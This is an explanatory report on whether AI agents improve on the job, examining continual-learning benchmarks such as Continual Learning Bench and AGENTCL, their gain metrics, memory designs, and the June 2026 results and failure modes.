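# On-the-Job Improvement in AI Models as a Leading Indicator for Capability Forecasts

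## What it means for a model to improve on the job

People usually get better at a job by doing it. Researchers use the term *continual learning* for the study of whether AI systems do the same. The answer affects how soon these systems could take over work that people now do.

Suppose a firm hires a bookkeeper and also sets up an AI agent, a language model connected to software tools so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Each reconciles fifty supplier accounts. By the fiftieth, the bookkeeper knows that one supplier bills freight separately, that "date" in the old spreadsheets means date of payment, and that the finance director wants the exceptions listed first. She picked up most of this without anyone setting out to teach her. The agent, in its simplest configuration, begins the fiftieth account exactly as it began the first, though it may have handled all fifty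 competently and faster than she did. If the freight charges confused it in the third account, they can confuse it in the same way in the fiftieth.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation of this kind. An agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose tables and columns have deliberately obscure names. Prices are in whole cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers what it has learned about the database should need fewer queries as it goes, which raises its score. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

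### The definition and its neighbours

A model improves on the job when, after deployment, it performs better on later tasks because of its experience with earlier ones. Published definitions of continual learning overlap with this one but differ in emphasis. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the history of the field, describes a system that keeps improving throughout its existence. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from sequences of professional assignments, adds that the system must retain useful prior knowledge. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) focuses on growing competence as the world changes, whether because new kinds of work arrive or because the facts behind familiar work go out of date.

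A model improves on the job when it gets better because of the work it has done there. Most confusion about the subject comes from overlooking this causal requirement. A firm that switches to its supplier's new model in June will probably see better work that month. This is progress, but it is not improvement on the job, because the developer produced the gain in training and the new model would do just as well for a competitor it had never worked for.

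High initial skill can mislead in a similar way. Asawa and colleagues point out that a generally strong system can score well without learning anything, and may outscore a weaker system that does learn from its experience. They therefore run the same system again without its earlier experience and call the difference between the two scores the gain.

Recall is harder to separate from improvement, because improvement usually depends on it. An agent may correctly recall from a long conversation that a client's financial year ends in June, and still prepare the accounts to December. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factual memory, a record of what the agent has learned about users and its surroundings, from experiential memory, which makes the agent better at solving problems. Many memory tests examine only factual memory, by asking questions about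 a long history and marking the answers. *Continual Learning Exam* applies the same objection to working state, the files and application data that persist between tasks. Working state lets an agent continue where it stopped, but this does not show that the agent has become more capable.

Users learn too. At the start of each session, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic advises users to add to the instruction file when the model makes the same mistake a second time. If the work then gets better, it is because a person noticed the pattern and wrote down the remedy. The firm benefits whether the model or the user did the learning, but a forecaster should distinguish between them, because improvement that needs a person's attention for every lesson cannot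 grow faster than that attention.

The boundary here is not sharp, since the model's own notes also draw on what a person told it. A more useful distinction is who decides what is worth keeping. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes a five-level scale. At the first level, fixed rules determine which experience an agent learns from and how it stores the result. At the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks. At the third, it can also do this in unfamiliar domains, without people designing a new procedure for each. The top two levels concern research, where the agent designs its own investigations and, at the highest level, chooses its own problems. *Continual Learning Exam* places current products such as Claude Cowork and Codex at the first level, with some signs of the second.

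### Why a deployed model starts each session unchanged

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training fixes and that determine how the model responds to any text. The weights hold everything the model knows without looking it up. The context window is the text the model can take into account at once: the request, the earlier conversation, any documents or tool results, and the response as it grows. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the company's flagship models have context windows of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

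A model's response depends on its weights and the text in its context window. Producing the response adds to that text but leaves the weights unchanged. When the session ends, the text is discarded, and the next session starts with the same weights and a new window. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this property statelessness and links it to agents' tendency to repeat the same reasoning errors.

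*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists three drawbacks of updating a model's weights as it is used: the updates require training infrastructure, each one needs a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and new training can overwrite earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem work for a company that makes an external memory system, so they have some interest in making weight updates look unattractive. But *Memento-Skills* (2026) also gives cost and complexity as the reason most agents run on fixed weights, and researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989. Developers can train a finished model further on new material alone, but it is hard to do so without damaging what the model already does well. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* therefore overstates the problem a little when it compares the situation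 to a driver who must repeat the whole driving course to learn parallel parking. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* mentions another practical obstacle in passing: one set of weights normally serves many users, and keeping a different set for each of them is costly and technically awkward.

### Three places to keep experience

The simplest place for an agent to keep what it learns is the context window. If the agent works through all fifty accounts in one long session, it still has the record of the first forty-nine when it reaches the last, and it can adapt to the examples and corrections in that record. This is called in-context learning. Some researchers doubt that it is really learning, since the model does not explicitly encode what it observes and relies heavily on what it already knew. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that it is learning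 in the mathematical sense, but that only experiments can fully characterise it. In practice, in-context learning is limited because the window fills up. Products then use compaction, in which the model summarises the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original, possibly with some details missing.

External memory is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and survives the end of a session. The model writes something down, and a later session reads it back into the context window. Luo and colleagues describe a progression from storing logs nearly verbatim, through correcting and annotating them, to drawing general rules from many similar episodes. The system that Tablan and colleagues built is near the end of this progression. After a task, the agent learns whether it succeeded and writes a single rule of the form "when this happens, do that", filed under the question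 a future agent might ask in the middle of a similar task. The future agent must then choose to search for it. Other systems save *skills*, which are reusable procedures or pieces of code, in much the same way. A lesson can therefore be lost if the first agent draws the wrong conclusion or files the lesson badly, or if the later agent never searches for it.

The last place to store a lesson is the model's weights. A developer or an automatic process trains the model further on records of its work, so that the lesson becomes part of how the model responds and takes up no room in the context window. The training may teach the model to imitate successful examples or reward it for good outcomes, and it may adjust all the weights or only a small added set. The model doesn't have to retrieve the lesson afterwards, but nobody can delete a mistaken lesson from the weights as they could from a note.

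*Continual Learning Exam* puts all of this into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system retains outside them, and e for the available experience, including any feedback. U is any update procedure, and n counts the updates. In an agent with fixed weights, θ stays the same and all the learning goes into s. The formula describes what changes but does not require the change to help, so an agent that saves fifty useless notes still satisfies it.

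### Whether saved notes count

Under a definition that AI safety researchers discussed in 2026, an agent is good at continual learning to the extent that it receives persistent updates while in use, gains new abilities from them efficiently, and avoids catastrophic forgetting of the abilities it already had. When a small group of researchers reviewed an earlier version, reviewers objected in two comments that it seemed to require changes to the weights, and so to exclude a model that writes skills for itself. The final version explicitly includes updates to the context, to stored memories, and to the agent's surrounding software and tools. Another reviewer questioned the clause about forgetting, because people's skills also decline with disuse.

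Much of the technical literature counts improvement outside the weights as continual learning. *Continual Learning Exam* includes retained memories and skills in its formal definition, and the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) treats both as means of continual learning outside the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* allows any update procedure, from retraining the model to editing a prompt, and compares the results. *Prosaic Continual Learning* goes further, arguing with fair confidence that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

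The opposing view is that real understanding has to be in the weights. Its proponents imagine a model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. They predict that it could not extend the subject. The ideas in the book build on one another in long chains (eigenvectors make no sense without matrices), and the model performs a limited number of sequential computation steps for each token. A student who works through the book for months changes her brain as she goes, whereas the model reads every page, including its own notes, with the same weights. Others reply that a model can write out intermediate explanations and read them back, which allows far more sequential computation than it can do for a single token, and that training could make it good at writing explanations it can use.

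If the sceptics are right, there is a limit to what notes can convey, and that limit might matter a great deal for research or any profession with its own dense body of concepts. But an agent has still improved when a note about freight charges stops it from repeating a mistake. The definition of on-the-job improvement covers any improvement, regardless of where the system stores it, so notes and skills count provided that they make later work better.

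### Two hard cases

Early in 2026, users of coding agents began to report behavior that fits none of the usual descriptions of on-the-job improvement. Given a new project, the agent would look through old ones on the same machine, find that a particular dataset had caused trouble two months before, and plan around the problem. Its weights were the same, and it had no saved lesson or memory file about the dataset. On a strict reading of "persistent updates", the agent had not changed, since only the contents of the disk were different.

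An agent that does better on a new project because it can read code from its earlier ones still seems to be improving on the job. Rerunning the new task without the old projects could confirm that they helped. But if a stranger's code would have helped as much, the agent is mainly showing skill at reading code, which it had from the first day, and its own experience matters only because it produced something worth reading. The same is partly true of a person who consults old files. It seems reasonable to count the case when the agent applies a lesson from old work to a different task, but not when it only resumes an unfinished job.

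Monthly retraining is the reverse case, in which the model's weights change but its claim to learning on the job is weaker. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines Anthropic collecting records of successful Claude Code sessions, adding them to the training of its next model and releasing the result every month. The essay says this is not continual learning. That is mostly right under the three-part definition, because each version stays fixed while in use and the update happens between deployments.

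But a month is an arbitrary interval. If the developer retrained the model every night, the bookkeeper's firm might find it hard to distinguish the arrangement from an employee who learns from each day's work. The source of the experience matters more than the interval. If training on the firm's own February accounts makes the March model better at that firm's accounts, the firm has an agent that improves on the job, though slowly. If the March model is better for everyone because it was trained on thousands of customers' sessions, the firm has received a better release, which it would also have received had it become a customer in March. Such pooled retraining could still raise output across an economy, even if no copy of the model ever learned anything about its employer.

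### Why forecasters look for a leading indicator here

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the outcome a forecaster cares about, and does so reliably enough to change the forecast. Building permits are a familiar example, because builders obtain them months before the houses are built and most permits lead to houses. On-the-job improvement is a candidate leading indicator for AI because many people think present systems still need it to reach artificial general intelligence. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that researchers often name it first when they say what those systems lack, and that it was the first reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave for expecting a longer wait than many at the leading laboratories do. If its absence does delay the automation of ordinary jobs, its arrival should be visible in controlled tests before firms reorganise their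 work around it, and well before employment or productivity statistics change. An early measurement could still be unreliable, for instance if agents learned to exploit the hidden regularities of a test database but became no better at retaining what they learned in an accounts department.

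## Telling learning apart from ability

Few published AI scores could serve as that early measurement, because the usual way of testing a model leaves it no chance to learn. A tester gives the model a problem, records the result, and resets the model before the next one. The problems are independent, so the tester can give them in any order and average the results into one percentage, which measures how well the model works from a fresh start. Two models that start out equally able get the same score, even if one would have improved a great deal over the series and the other not at all.

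Even when a test lets an agent keep its memory between tasks, a change in accuracy doesn't by itself show how much the agent learned. Suppose an agent keeps its records while it reconciles fifty supplier accounts, and its accuracy rises from 60% on the first ten to 80% on the last ten. It may have learned something, or the last ten suppliers may send simpler invoices, so that an agent with no memory would have improved just as much. If the accounts get harder instead, an agent that learns a lot can show no change in accuracy. The order of the accounts also matters, because an account that explains the freight charges can help only with the accounts that come after it. Average accuracy over the whole series doesn't isolate learning either, because it also reflects the skill the agent started with.

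Testers also cannot measure learning by stringing together problems from existing benchmarks, although Asawa and colleagues hear this suggestion more than any other. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. Solving the first problem does little to help with the second, so testers could not tell from a flat performance curve across the exam how well the solver learns.

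### Running the same system twice

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, deals with difficulty and starting skill by running each system through the same sequence twice. In the stateful run the system may keep whatever it likes from one problem to the next: the full record, its own notes, even changes to its weights. In the stateless run the testers restore it to its original condition before every problem. For each problem, or instance, t, the gain is then:

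gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

A hard instance lowers the scores both with and without experience, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the gain, which is the difference between them. Suppose a system scores 0.8 with experience and 0.7 without on the fifth instance, then 0.5 with and 0.2 without on the thirtieth. Its score with experience has fallen by 0.3, but its gain has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. On the first instance, the gain should be zero apart from chance, because the system has no experience yet. To limit the effect of order, the researchers repeat nearly all the stateful runs five times and, where the task allows, shuffle the instances within each phase of the sequence.

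A system can show gain even if its scores don't visibly rise over time. In the database task, the stateless version of one system often scored zero while the stateful version held a modest score, so the gain came from fewer failures.

Scores on different tasks come in different units, and a system that starts near the top has little room to rise. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the average gain by the room left above the stateless score, a ratio that education researchers had already used to compare physics classes:

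normalized gain = (stateful mean − stateless mean) / (maximum − stateless mean)

On a task with a maximum score of 1, a system that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalized gain of 25%. A stronger system that goes from 0.70 to 0.73 has gained 0.03 out of a possible 0.30, or 10%. The first system learned more by this measure, but an employer would still prefer the second because it does better work on average.

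The percentage alone doesn't show how well a system performs or how much its score improved. A system that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalized gain of 25%, though its score rose by only a third as much as the first system's. The percentage also depends on where the researchers set the maximum. In the poker task, the maximum is the estimated profit of an expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the start, whereas any learner must play some hands to find it out. So no system is likely to reach 100%, and it is unclear how close a capable person would get. In November 2026, Snorkel AI, the data company that helped develop the benchmark, was still working on human baselines for some of the tasks, according to the leaderboard page that Asawa and colleagues maintain.

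Losses can also outweigh gains, because normalized gain can't exceed 100% but can fall far below −100%. A system that drops from 0.90 to 0.70, for example, has a normalized gain of −200%. On a task about disease survival, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a notepad did worse with its experience than without it, and its normalized gain, calculated from the published totals, was about −48%. Since the six tasks count equally, that task lowers the system's average gain by eight points, to 7.8%. The leaderboard gives the same system 15.6%. Forecasters should be cautious about reading much into a difference of a few points between two aggregate scores.

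Gain is also a net figure. In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) split what four memory systems had stored into single claims, then removed one claim at a time and compared performance on later tasks. Between 12% and 33% of the claims made performance worse, depending on the system and the task. An agent can therefore show a substantial gain even when many of its stored claims are harmful.

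### What a sequence must contain

The subtraction isolates the effect of experience, but experience can only help if the sequence of instances is suitable. Asawa and colleagues set three conditions for such a sequence. It must leave *headroom*, meaning that every system should start well below the maximum and the shortfall should come from local facts that no amount of general training would supply. The instances must share a *hidden structure* that an agent can discover and reuse. The environment must also provide *usable feedback*, such as error messages, test results or correct answers, so that early instances carry information about later ones.

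| Task | Instances | What an agent can discover | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 | Table layout and data formats | Share of the query budget left unused |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 | Where code and tests sit in two software projects | Share of the step budget left unused |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 | Radio channels in use, including silent ones | Overlap with the channels really in use |
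| Cohort Studies | 20 | Traits that predict survival in a fictional disease | Improvement on a naive estimate |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 | Fixed weaknesses of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales Prediction | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | Accuracy of a five-year forecast |

Two or three specialists in each field reviewed every task. They judged whether it resembled real work, whether knowledge from early instances would carry over, and whether performance would measurably improve.

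Some of the tasks satisfy the conditions better than others. The two projects in Codebase Adaptation are public, so a model may have seen their layout in training, which weakens the claim of headroom. In Cohort Studies, the agent never learns its score and has to judge from the consistency of successive studies whether its approach is working. The reviewers thought people could learn this task, but Asawa and colleagues found the least learning on it. That result alone doesn't show whether the agents learn poorly or the feedback gives them too little information.

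The database task meets the conditions most clearly. Its database holds 50,000 products from each of three categories (office products, electronics and musical instruments) in ten tables. The columns have names like "prc" and "vrf", and the categories differ in ways that are not apparent from the names. For example, electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of subcategories. One column for office products contains an out-of-date average rating, included to catch an agent that does not look closely.

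An agent that already knows that electronics is group 2 and that "vrf" marks a verified purchase can count the verified purchases in the electronics data with one query. An agent without that experience needs two or three. A wrong answer scores 0. With the budget of 15 queries, a correct answer scores 0.93 after one query and 0.80 after three, so the gain over an agent that needs three is 0.13. The official maximum of 1 would require a correct answer with no queries, which is hardly possible for a count, so normalized gain somewhat understates how much of the learnable material an agent has learned.

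After the twentieth question, the researchers migrate the database. Some changes are easy to notice, because a query to a renamed table fails. Others are harder to notice. Electronics gains a column of updated prices but keeps the old one, so an agent that still uses the old column gets a plausible wrong answer and no error. A new text column for verified purchases covers only 70% of the office reviews.

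It is unclear how much of this the agent must notice by itself. The paper treats detecting the migration as part of the challenge, but when Asawa and colleagues presented the benchmark in August 2026, they said the model is told about it. If so, the task mainly measures whether an agent can revise its beliefs. An agent without notice must also recognise that they need revising, which is the harder part in most jobs.

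### Splitting gain into stability and plasticity

Two systems with the same gain can learn in quite different ways. Each task has phases, such as a run of hands against one poker opponent. On the first instance of a phase the system has only what it learned earlier, while on the remaining instances it has also seen something of the new conditions. Asawa and colleagues credit gain on the opening instances to stability, the ability to keep useful old knowledge when conditions change. They credit the rest to plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge quickly:

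stability = (share of opening instances × their mean gain) / (maximum − stateless mean)

plasticity = (share of other instances × their mean gain) / (maximum − stateless mean)

Stability and plasticity add up to the normalized gain. The system that went from 0.40 to 0.55 might have worked through twenty instances in four phases of five, in which case a fifth of the instances opened a phase. If its gain averaged 0.03 on those four and 0.18 on the other sixteen, its stability is 0.2 × 0.03 / 0.60, or 1%, and its plasticity is 0.8 × 0.18 / 0.60, or 24%. This system adapts quickly within a phase but carries almost none of its gain into the next. If the gain had averaged 0.15 on both groups, stability would have been 5% and plasticity 20%.

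Few instances open a phase, so stability will usually look small next to plasticity. It therefore makes more sense to compare the stability of two systems than to compare one system's stability with its plasticity. The stability estimate is also fragile because it depends on so few instances. In the poker task, only five of the 120 hands open a phase, and the first of those comes before there is anything to remember.

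The researchers illustrate a failure of stability with an agent that forecasts furniture sales. After one year's score, the agent concluded that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next score, it concluded the opposite and forecast a rise from 321 to 580. It had let the latest observation override what it knew about the long-run trend.

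Their example of poor plasticity is less convincing. On the fifteenth of the twenty survival studies, an agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to some other study and gave them all the same estimate, although earlier studies had supplied relevant evidence. That looks more like a failure to use old knowledge, but the calculation counts it against plasticity because the fifteenth study comes third in its phase. The split shows when experience helped but not why, which requires looking at what the agent did. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which gives agents a series of machine-learning experiments to run, partly addresses this by separately measuring how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, its exploration and its final result.

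### Why uncontrolled task lists fail

If the choice of sequence matters as much as this suggests, the same memory system should look good on one list of tasks and useless on another. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing two kinds of task sequence. In *compositional streams*, early tasks yield a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working that later tasks can reuse. For example, a coding stream might ask for a function and later for a program that calls it. *Naive streams* are not designed to allow such reuse.

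The tasks covered coding, deep research and language reasoning. All the memory designs left the model's weights alone. One of them, MemProbe, was the researchers' own: it stores past interactions, insights and skills, and filters out unreliable ones when it consolidates them. The coding results appear in Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, an automated compilation of benchmark scores:

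| Memory design | Naive stream (% correct) | Compositional stream (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 44.8 |
| MemProbe | 43.1 | 66.7 |
| ExpRAG | 39.6 | 62.5 |
| ReMem | 41.7 | 58.3 |
| DC-RS | 35.4 | 48.6 |
| LangMem | 39.6 | 44.4 |
| Mem0 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| AWM | 44.5 | 39.6 |

On the naive stream, the seven designs score within about nine points of one another, and none beats the agent with no memory. On the compositional stream, their scores span 27 points, and AWM drops from best of the seven to worst. Someone who saw only the naive-stream results would conclude that memory is useless and, if forced to choose a design, would choose the wrong one.

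When earlier tasks contain nothing that later tasks need, even a perfect memory cannot help. Differences between memory designs then come partly from chance and partly from the harm they do by filling the context window with irrelevant material. A design that retrieves almost nothing will look as good as any. Naive streams are still worth running because they expose this harm. In Wizwand's *Agent Task Performance on AgentBoard ScienceWorld Naive Stream*, which covers simulated science experiments, ReMem and ExpRAG start at about 59%, compared with 64.4% for the agent without memory.

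Real jobs lie somewhere between the two kinds of stream. A compositional stream tests whether an agent can reuse its work when the designers have guaranteed something to reuse, and Continual Learning Bench similarly guarantees a structure to discover. Neither measures how much of an accountant's year offers such opportunities. A forecaster who uses a benchmark gain to predict a gain at work has to get that figure elsewhere.

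### Short sequences, hidden costs and weak baselines

The sequences in Continual Learning Bench run from 12 to 120 instances, while a person may do thousands of similar tasks in a few years. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that longer sequences cost more and are harder to validate. It is unclear which way the short sequences bias the results. They probably favour systems that keep everything in the context window, since the window has less time to fill up. Asawa (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the tasks may have been too short to expose the limits of that approach. But short sequences would also miss any improvement that began only after several hundred tasks.

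Longer tests are starting to appear. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through them in sequence generally improved performance, but the gains varied widely between models and domains. The subtasks get progressively harder, so a raw learning curve would be especially misleading. *Continual Learning Exam* is larger, with nearly 24,000 input files and 19 simulated applications. In its main setting, however, an agent must pass each level to unlock the next, so a weak agent may never get enough experience to show whether it can learn.

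The objection about cost is easier to answer. An agent that rereads the record of thirty earlier questions may save two database queries, but the reading may cost far more than the queries would have. Gain includes the saving but not the added cost. Asawa and colleagues report the cost of each run alongside gain and reward, and it bears little relation to learning. The most expensive system cost about eight times as much as the cheapest and had roughly half its gain. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a stricter comparison, judging a memory system by its gains under a fixed compute budget. The version without memory could then use the compute saved by not running the memory system to think longer about each task. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) applied equal budgets to tools that automatically improve an agent, over two successive phases. The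 improvements built on one another only when the procedure included a safeguard against losing earlier ones.

A weak baseline is more misleading, because it can produce a large gain for a system that still performs badly. In Cohort Studies, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest total score of twelve systems, −0.78, and also the largest gain, 0.80. A negative score means that its survival estimates were worse than repeating the study's overall average for every group. The gain was large because its stateless total was even lower, at −1.58. The same model with a plain context window scored +0.58 in its stateless run. Either the notepad setup hurt the performance of an agent that had nothing to write in it, or the baseline run was a bad one.

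It is hard to say which, because Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once. They reason correctly that order cannot affect a system that forgets everything, but chance can still change its score. In the codebase task, GPT-5.4's stateless totals range from 8.1 to 10.0 across setups. The memory system ACE finished with a slightly higher stateful total than Mem0, yet Mem0 has nearly twice the gain, solely because its baseline was lower. The margins of error leave out uncertainty in the baseline, since they are the same for gain as for reward.

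Huang and Ma, who reused the benchmark's tasks, dealt with this by averaging five stateless runs into a single reference for all the methods they compared. This is a clear improvement for comparing memory systems on one model. It would not work for comparing different models, because with a common reference the results would again partly reflect each model's starting skill.

Commercial agents now come with built-in memory, so even a fair stateless baseline may be the wrong comparison for some purposes. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten models with various combinations of agent software and memory. For every model, every memory setup beat the same software with no memory. But an added memory system did worse than the software's built-in memory in 11 of 50 cases, 8 of them with software whose built-in notes and skills were already strong. A developer who reports only the comparison with no memory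 can present something customers already have as a new advance.

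## Learning held in the context window

In June 2026, Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems on Continual Learning Bench. Agents that kept the whole record of their work in the context window learned more on average than agents with more elaborate memory systems.

### How a model with fixed weights adapts

A model reads the text in its window as a series of tokens. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers that represents what the token means in that position. To do so, it compares the token with earlier ones and draws in information from those that seem relevant, a step called attention. The weights determine how the model compares tokens, but the information it draws in depends on the text in the window.

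Suppose the agent in the database task finds a column named "prc" with the value 1999 and answers that a cable costs $1,999. The environment marks the answer wrong. The agent looks at a few more rows and writes that electronics prices must be in cents. The question, the mistake, the correction and the conclusion all stay in the context window. When the agent is later asked for the average price of headphones, it attends to that exchange and divides by 100. The weights are the same for both questions, and only the text in the window has changed.

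Models acquire the ability to learn from context during ordinary training, because the best guess at a document's next word often depends on a convention set earlier in the document. A single example can be enough for this kind of learning, which is a great advantage over retraining.

The first limit is the size of the context window. If each of the bookkeeping agent's supplier accounts adds 10,000 tokens to the record, a hundred accounts fill a window of a million tokens. After that, the agent must drop or summarise part of the record.

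Rereading becomes expensive long before the window is full. Providers reduce the cost by caching, which stores the results already computed for unchanged text. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens of fresh input in mid-2026 and $0.50 per million tokens read from the cache. If the agent calls the model ten times per account, it rereads about 122 million tokens of old record over fifty accounts. That costs about $61 with perfect caching and over $600 with no caching. Doubling the number of accounts roughly quadruples the bill, because each later account requires rereading a longer record.

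A longer record also makes each lesson harder to use, because the model has to pick out the relevant exchange from everything else in the window. Asawa and colleagues found that even the plain-context agents relied too much on recent instances and gave too little weight to earlier phases that still mattered.

An agent loses what it learned in its context window when the session ends. Each copy of an agent also has its own window, so ten copies working on ten accounts at once learn nothing from one another unless something outside the window passes information between them.

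### The June 2026 results

Asawa and colleagues tested five kinds of setup besides plain context. The notepad gives the model a page of notes to update at every turn. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE keeps a playbook and revises it after each instance. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial coding agents. Each worked through a task in one continuous conversation, compacting it as it grew. The researchers averaged five runs per task, but ran Codex only once on five of the six tasks.

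In the table, gain is normalized and measured against the same system without its experience. Reward is measured against a fixed baseline, where zero is the level of GPT-5.4 with its context wiped before every instance. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Setup | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
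| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
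| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

Plain context with Sonnet 4.6 came first on both measures, but its lead in gain over Claude Code is much smaller than the margins of error. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory. The best check of this is GPT-5.4, which they ran in five setups. Mem0 equalled plain context on gain, at almost the same cost. It did better on the database and the codebase, while plain context did better on spectrum monitoring and sales. The notepad and ACE were well behind, and ACE was also the most expensive system in the test. The evidence is fairly strong that a memory system can waste money and lose information, but weaker that plain context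 is better than the best memory systems.

The larger models did not learn more, and being strong in mid-2026 did not reliably make a model good at learning from a sequence. Opus 4.7 gained less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much as Gemini 3 Flash. Even with all its experience, Gemini 3.1 Pro in plain context scored below GPT-5.4 with no experience.

### Where the agents learned

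The averages conceal large differences between the six domains. The next table gives normalized gains by domain, calculated from the published totals.

| Domain | Average gain of the twelve systems | Gain of plain context with Sonnet 4.6 | Systems with a positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales Prediction | 52% | 71% | 12 |
| Database Exploration | 23% | 25% | 12 |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 21% | 24% | 12 |
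| Codebase Adaptation | 6% | 23% | 8 |
| Exploitable Poker | −2% | 3% | 7 |
| Cohort Studies | −4% | 7% | 5 |

Sales accounts for almost half of the leading system's overall result. Without it, Sonnet's average gain would be about 16% instead of 25.4%.

The design of the sales task helps explain this. Each year the agent receives only one shop's sales for the previous year, and it must forecast five years of demand across all three shops. An agent without experience has to estimate growth from that single year, while one with experience also has data from earlier years. Its working folder carries over, so it can keep the data and even the forecasting models it has fitted. The leading system's score had risen by the third instance and stayed higher afterward. This is improvement on the job, but much of it comes from having more data, some of which is in files rather than the context window.

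Keeping a record also helps in spectrum monitoring, because the agent must list silent channels as well as active ones. If a transmitter at 395 MHz appeared in two earlier radio scans and is missing from the seventh, the agent can list it as dormant only if it has a record of those earlier scans. Every system gained substantially on this task except ACE, whose gain was practically zero.

Poker and the survival studies require inference as well as memory. In poker, an agent has to infer an opponent's fixed strategy from hands whose results depend heavily on the cards. In the survival studies, it has to work out which traits matter from biased samples that use different column names. The June systems were probably good at accumulating facts and poor at inferring a hidden cause from noisy evidence, though six tasks are too few to establish that.

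Codebase Adaptation is harder to classify. Asawa and colleagues describe the leading system's curves with and without experience as overlapping, but its totals show a 23% gain. That figure deserves little weight, because Sonnet's whole gain was 2.7 points and a single baseline run on this task can vary by nearly two points by chance.

### How the learning failed

In the database task, agents often held on to a mistaken early belief after the environment had marked answers based on it as wrong. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong conclusion stays in the context window beside its correction. The agent may also have repeated the conclusion in several steps before the correction, so the wrong version can appear more often than the right one.

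Agents also made the opposite mistake of overreacting to the latest result. The sales agent that switched its forecast for a bed frame from flat to steep did so after its score fell from 0.945 to 0.936. That score covered 75 forecasts at once, so a drop of 0.009 carried almost no information about one product. Asawa and colleagues remarked in August that a person told first "too high" and then "too low" would settle in between.

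An agent that sticks to its first belief and an agent that follows only the latest result both fail to weigh a new observation against the number of earlier ones. The context window holds no running count of observations unless the agent writes one down.

The agent also failed to use useful experience. In the survival study, for example, it gave 28 patient groups the same estimate. Variables such as family history and a protein ratio defined those groups. Both were missing from the new data, but the agent had seen them in earlier studies and did not recognise that it should apply what it knew. It scored 0.005, almost exactly what the naive baseline would have scored.

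Memory systems could reduce performance. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands of poker when it had no prior experience, but only 115 when it had its notes from earlier hands. With plain context instead of a notepad, the same model improved slightly, from 317 to 340. Asawa and colleagues tentatively suggest that such results occur because a model that has put effort into processing its experience into notes may rely on them too heavily to revise them when new information arrives.

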